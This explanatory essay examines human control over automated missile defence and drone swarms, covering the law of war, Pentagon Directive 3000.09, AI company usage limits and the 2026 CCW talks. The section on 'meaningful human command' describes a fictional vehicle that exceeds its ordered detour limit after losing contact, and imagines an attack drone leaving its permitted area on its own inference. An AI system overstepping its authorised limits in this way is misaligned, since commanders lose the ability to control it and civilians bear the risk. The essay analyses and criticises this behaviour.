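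If a person must approve each target, a swarm soon needs more staff than it was meant to save. Suppose each of 100 drones reports a possible target every ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to examine each report. That makes 2,000 seconds of work every 600 seconds, enough to occupy at least four people full-time. One person could approve every target for a swarm of this size only if the drones reported less often, which means trusting their software to leave out some possible targets.

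Approving an area and a set of criteria in advance suits large swarms much better. The OFFSET results support using this method to assign tasks, because choosing a play is this kind of decision, but they do not show that it is safe for authorising attacks. No published experiment appears to compare how often advance approval and target-by-target approval lead to wrong engagements. Advance approval also becomes less reliable over time. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one will arrive is 8 per cent in the first ten minutes and 39 per cent within an hour. A short time limit therefore does much to keep the approval valid.

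Showing the operator how uncertain the software is could help with both missiles and swarms, provided the uncertainty estimate is accurate. The West Point experiment suggests that trained people pay attention to information about a system's reliability, although it used a general statement about testing rather than a live confidence score. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust.

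An independent view of the target may help operators more than a better explanation of the software's reasoning. Bode and Watts quote the maker of Crotale, a French air defence missile, as saying that its infrared camera lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which radar alone does not. This is a manufacturer's claim, but a camera can plausibly reveal a mistake that a confidence score based on the radar track would not show. But looking at the picture takes time, and a camera may not help in cloud or at long range.

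Experience strongly supports training crews on the system's mistakes, but there is very little experimental evidence for it. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that teach crews when to distrust the software, and the review by Lyell and Coiera gives some reason to expect this to work, since people seem to check more when they have seen a system fail. But no published trial has compared how air defence crews with and without such training handle the same false tracks. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's research laboratory planned tests of new training for Patriot crews. According to Bode and Watts, the tests did not go ahead as planned and never led to major changes. They consider good training necessary but warn that it cannot make up for having only a few seconds to decide.

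Some researchers want software to monitor the operator's workload and take over tasks when it gets too high. That could prevent short periods of overload like those in the OFFSET trials. But if commanders become overloaded mainly when a plan stops working, the software would reduce their role when their judgement matters most. Longo warns that such arrangements can become routine, leaving operators formally responsible but without any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Blame for an accident then tends to fall on whoever was closest to the controls.

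### Command instead of control?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armed forces should stop trying to keep people in direct control. They propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced in 2023. The idea comes from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and lets them decide how. Under this proposal, some subordinates would be machines.

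They give three main reasons against constant supervision. It cancels out the speed that makes autonomous systems useful. It also needs a reliable communications link, which an enemy can jam. And armed forces already assign responsibility through a chain of command, so a commander could remain accountable for a machine without watching it continuously.

In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to ask for guidance if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without guidance. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery.

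Hepworth and colleagues present this as sensible initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. An attack drone that lost contact, inferred that the commander's purpose justified leaving its permitted area, and found a target there would be much more worrying. The story cannot show how often real machines would interpret an order correctly, because Hepworth and colleagues chose its ending. They acknowledge that machines cannot take part in mutual trust, which is one of the foundations of mission command, and that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure whether a machine understands an order. They also make good communication a basic requirement, even though their proposal is meant to work when communication fails.

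The main objection is that command moves human judgement too far from the act. Bode and Watts argue that control at the point of use matters more than earlier decisions, such as those made during design. If circumstances change after an order is given, a human subordinate can recognise that the order no longer makes sense and refuse to carry it out. A drone can respond only to changes that its software can detect.

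Hepworth and colleagues can fairly reply that direct control is often an illusion. An operator with six seconds, or with 100 drones, may have less influence than a commander who spent an hour setting careful limits. Automatic missile defence already depends on decisions made in advance, such as a captain's decision to switch on Phalanx. But the limits work only while the situation stays roughly as the commander expected, which is much more likely around a warship at sea than in a kill box beside a road.

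## What do laws and policies require of human control?

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each shot that a missile defence or a drone swarm fires. The law of war limits what people may attack and sets how much care they must take, whatever weapon they use. Governments have discussed for more than a decade whether those rules are enough for weapons that select targets by pre-defined criteria. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the discussions for another two years.

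### A decision at six and an attack at nine

Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it. The United States, Israel and India have not, but its basic principles bind them as customary law, which develops from the practice of states.

Suppose an officer approves a kill box for a swarm at 6 a.m., with the target profile "tank", and the drones attack at 9 a.m. Each rule requires the officer to know something different.

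The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Enemy tanks are plainly military objectives, so choosing the target profile is easy. It is harder to know what else the software will classify as a tank, and whether it can recognise a crew that is trying to surrender. The officer therefore needs test results from similar ground and weather.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The expected harm and the advantage can both change in the three hours before the drones attack. At the rate in the earlier example, one civilian vehicle every two hours on average, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one enters the box in that time. The tanks may also become less important. The law has no formula for "excessive", so a programmer cannot turn it into a threshold unless a commander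 first decides how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify.

The protocol does not settle whether a swarm of 30 drones striking 30 vehicles carries out one attack or 30. This matters because harm that looks acceptable across the whole operation could be excessive at a single vehicle.

Under the duty to take precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and they must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An officer who learns at 8 a.m. that a family has driven into the box can cancel only if the drones still have a link. The word "feasible" gives some leeway to a crew that has ten seconds to react, but much less to an officer who had time at 6 a.m. to choose a shorter mission or drones that could receive a recall.

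Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The review happens long before any attack, so the officer needs to know which circumstances it covered. A review of a swarm's use in open desert would be little help in judging whether it could lawfully be used beside a road. Governments also disagree about when a software update needs a new review.

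These rules also apply to missile defence, because the protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence. But they do not protect everyone a false engagement can kill. The rule of distinction gave legal protection to the passengers of the Iranian airliner shot down in 1988, but not to the crew of the British Tornado shot down in 2003, because it does not cover an attacker's own side. A missile defence system could therefore comply with the law of war and still endanger friendly pilots.

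### Is a type of target specific enough?

The protocol bans attacks that people cannot direct at "a specific military objective". SIPRI (2023) describes a dispute over how specific the objective has to be when a weapon uses a target profile. Some lawyers think a class of targets, such as tanks, is specific enough, and others disagree.

*Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war centre, argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets, the attacker must still verify that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher. The article cites draft rules from 1958 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Under those rules, a target had to belong to a recognised military category and be "duly identified".

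Sari (2026), a legal scholar, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the individual object. At 6 a.m. the officer can decide that enemy tanks are lawful targets, and testers may already have measured how reliable the software is. But the drones gather the information and pick out the vehicle only at 9 a.m. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify a target at the time they activate the weapon.

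This seems right, since the vehicle that needs protection may not be in the box at 6 a.m. This doesn't mean a person has to look at every target, since crews already rely on radar for objects they cannot see. But people who hand part of the task to a machine need to know how well it does that part. In the earlier example of a road with 100 lorries for every tank, an object that scored 0.9 for "tank" had only an 8 per cent chance of being one, so an officer who relied on that score could hardly claim to have verified the target.

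Phalanx raises the same issue in a milder form, because a captain can switch the gun on minutes before it fires.

### Directive 3000.09

The American armed forces have no general rule that a person must be in the loop. The Pentagon issued its main policy on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. CNAS (2023) published the new text with comments by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original.

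The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2022) explains that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that the right level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Commanders can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. This flexibility suits missile defence, but makes it hard for outsiders to show that a particular arrangement falls short of the requirement.

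The testing duties are firmer. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't finish within those limits, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A swarm that has lost its link to the operator cannot get that input, so it would have to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2012 version also required new tests if the way a system operated changed, for example through machine learning.

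Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Each time, the reviewers include the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive exempts some defences from the senior review. An operator must supervise the weapon, its targets must be "materiel" (equipment, not people), and it must be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks on staffed installations or crewed platforms. A related exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations. For the kinds of weapon described earlier, the rules would work roughly like this:

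| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a warship | No, it is local defence |
| Interceptor drones that pick their own targets around a base | No, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment |
| Patriot in automatic mode, covering a wide region | Unclear, because "local" has no set distance |
| A swarm that attacks only vehicles an operator has selected | No, because it counts as semi-autonomous |
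| A swarm that finds and attacks tanks in a kill box | Yes |

An exempt weapon still has to go through testing and legal review. The word "materiel" excludes people as targets, but a crewed jet counts as equipment, so the word would not have excluded the F/A-18 that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in use in February 2026, when a Pentagon contract with the AI company OpenAI cited it. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. It has no general duty to tell the public about waivers, so outsiders can't easily judge how strictly it applies the senior review.

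### AI companies' limits on weapons

OpenAI's contract followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to make AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons permanently. Pentagon officials answered that they did not want to use AI that way, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits.

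On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. It bars the military from using OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so this clause may exclude very little. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud. This is a more practical limit, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use them. A cloud model could still help plan a swarm's mission before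 launch.

The dispute also involved missile defence. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile. The two sides gave different accounts of his answer, and Anthropic said it had already agreed to missile defence uses. The question is a fair test of how a company's rule would work in an emergency, but Phalanx and Patriot were firing automatically decades before language models existed. Company limits are likely to matter more for swarms, whose operators may want a language model to turn orders into plans.

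### The expert group's text

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore write possible rules but not decide whether they would be binding.

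The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a preparatory meeting that month, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report affirms that the law of war applies and calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and ways to hold people accountable.

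It also contains the first definition on which the group reached consensus, quoted in Sari's blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can find a target, choose it and attack it with fatal results, without intervention from its operator.

The definition depends on what a system can do, and Phalanx can hit a crewed aircraft, so it is not excluded just because incoming missiles have nobody inside. Setting the criteria beforehand probably does not count as intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same group, made clear that a system could still meet the definition if a person had set its target parameters.

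The definition fits swarms well, because one drone may spot a vehicle, a second may confirm it and a third may attack, and they can swap roles in flight. Sari points out that the same wording could cover sensors and computers that only might contribute to an attack. An unarmed scouting drone or a distant radar might then need its own legal review. Earlier drafts avoided this by requiring the parts to be "functionally integrated".

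The experts weakened the text to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States, by contrast, called the paragraphs on human judgement "critical advances".

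Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states would accept the experts' work as a basis for such negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of its final days. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

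Early in the week, a clear majority of delegations supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, others had proposed alternatives to nearly every important word. On Friday, "protocol" was changed to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still gave the experts a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

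JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also reports that the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

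The headlines overstate the importance of the change of verb, because any party could have blocked the result of a negotiation too. Nobody has committed to a binding text, which is the bigger loss.

Supporters could also use the convention's own rules, which let a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). That takes 65 of the 128 parties, and JURIST cites the campaign's count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. However, some of the 98 may be unwilling to defy the United States and Russia, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was agreed without the United States, Russia or China and still greatly reduced the use of mines, but several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025.

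### Where governments and campaigners stand

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus would not qualify, because soldiers may use it one day and civilians the next. In a separate paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for limits on area and duration, effective supervision, and use only where no civilians are present. The Group's July draft included neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to objectives by nature.

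Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, wants a binding treaty with similar prohibitions and meaningful human control over all other systems.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the September meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. The United States wants to spell out how existing law applies and have states share their practices voluntarily. India supports more discussion and opposes stigmatising the technology. China's position is more ambiguous. It supports developing rules by consensus, but in 2022 it proposed a very narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon, whose criteria include being impossible to stop and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that Israel opposed a binding treaty in November.

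Ukraine has a strong interest in weapons that keep working when Russia jams their links. Even so, it reportedly bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, a rule close to one of the ICRC's proposals. Ukrainian officials have discussed loosening the ban.

Few of these positions mention missile defence or swarms by name, so much of this table is inference:

| Position | Missile defence | A swarm that finds its own targets |
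|---|---|---|
| **ICRC** | Acceptable against missiles, within limits | Banned against people or if unpredictable, and otherwise only against objects such as tanks, away from civilians |
| **Stop Killer Robots** | Seemed to accept Phalanx and Iron Dome in 2020 | Banned against people, and otherwise needs meaningful human control |
| **United States** | Exempt from senior review if local and supervised | Allowed after senior review |
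| **Russia, India and Israel** | Existing law and national policy | The same |
| **China** | Outside its narrow definition if people can stop it | The same |
| **Ukraine** | Its reported ban would not stop automatic interception of drones | Allowed against equipment, but not against people |

Votes in the UN General Assembly show how widely states support action, though they are not binding. A resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, with 11 abstentions, and another by 166 to 3 in 2024, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third, according to Asia Times, and five opposed it at the committee stage. The United States had voted for the first two but joined Russia in opposing the third. India opposed the first.

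### Is missile defence a special case?

Many people who want to restrict autonomous weapons would still allow missile defence. Their usual reasons are that it targets objects, works in a confined setting and lets a person override it.

One good reason to allow automated missile defence is that its targets are objects, and a ballistic missile in flight never has an innocent use. But the system can mistake something else for a missile. In 2003, Patriot's target profiles described missiles, yet it shot down aircraft and killed three airmen. The same reasoning would also allow a drone swarm to hunt tanks, which have crews inside, because the ICRC counts tanks as military objectives by nature.

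CNA (2018), an American research organisation, listed air defence among the environments where civilians are rare or easy to identify. That is true for Phalanx on the open sea, but it was not true near Bandar Abbas in 1988 or Tehran in 2020, where air defences shot down two airliners and killed 466 people. People chose to fire in both cases, but software in automatic mode would have faced the same crowded airspace and been less able to notice anything odd.

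Bode and Watts dispute the third reason because they think operators often have too little time and information for an override to give them much control. They also worry that if governments present air defence as a model of human control, a few seconds to veto a strike could become the accepted standard for every autonomous weapon, including those that attack people on the ground.

Defenders of these systems can reply that holding fire also kills people, and that a captain exercises real control by deciding when to switch on the gun. This is a strong reply for a ship under missile attack, but it justifies automatic mode by the danger and the surroundings, not by the ability to override the gun.

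It would be better to judge each use of a weapon by its target and setting than to accept any weapon that a human can override. Phalanx firing at missiles on the open sea would clearly be acceptable. Patriot firing automatically at aircraft near civilian air routes would not be, however many people supervised it. Operators using a swarm in a kill box would have to show that the area was as free of civilians as the sea around a warship, and on most battlefields they could not.

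### Who answers for a false engagement?

A March 2026 draft of the experts' text stated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed. That statement does not settle which person or institution is responsible.

Criminal law applies to few false engagements. An attack on civilians is generally a war crime only if someone attacked them on purpose or knowingly, although some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who honestly believed that a kill box was empty did not intend to hit a family, and software has no intentions in the legal sense. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who ignored test results or switched off a safeguard. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the Tor that shot down the Ukrainian airliner to ten years in prison, but a person had fired without permission. If the Tor had fired automatically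 because its bearings were wrong, the court would have had to look for whoever misaligned it or chose to switch it on.

States can be responsible even if no individual committed a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting liability. Relatives had also sued the American government and the companies that helped build Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992, because American law broadly protects them from claims over combat. The maker of a swarm's software would probably rely on the same protection.

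Armed forces can also discipline their own people, but they do so unevenly. The captain of *Gettysburg* lost his command, while nobody on *Vincennes* was formally punished. Armed forces are also more likely to discipline the crew that fired than the people who wrote the criteria or delayed fixing the IFF.

Accountability is harder to establish when drones operate without a link to an operator. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals do not address the lack of accountability for such weapons, according to a summary by the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch research centre for international law. Stop Killer Robots maintains that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That seems too strong, since a commander can be held accountable for launching a weapon that nobody could stop, although the commander may know nothing about a fault that caused it to kill people.

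Armed forces could narrow this gap without waiting for a treaty by recording who approved each layer of the criteria. One person would sign for the target profile and its tests, and another for the area, time limit and mode. If a swarm then destroyed a lorry full of civilians, investigators could find out whether an officer had failed to check the road or someone had approved software that could not tell a lorry from a tank.
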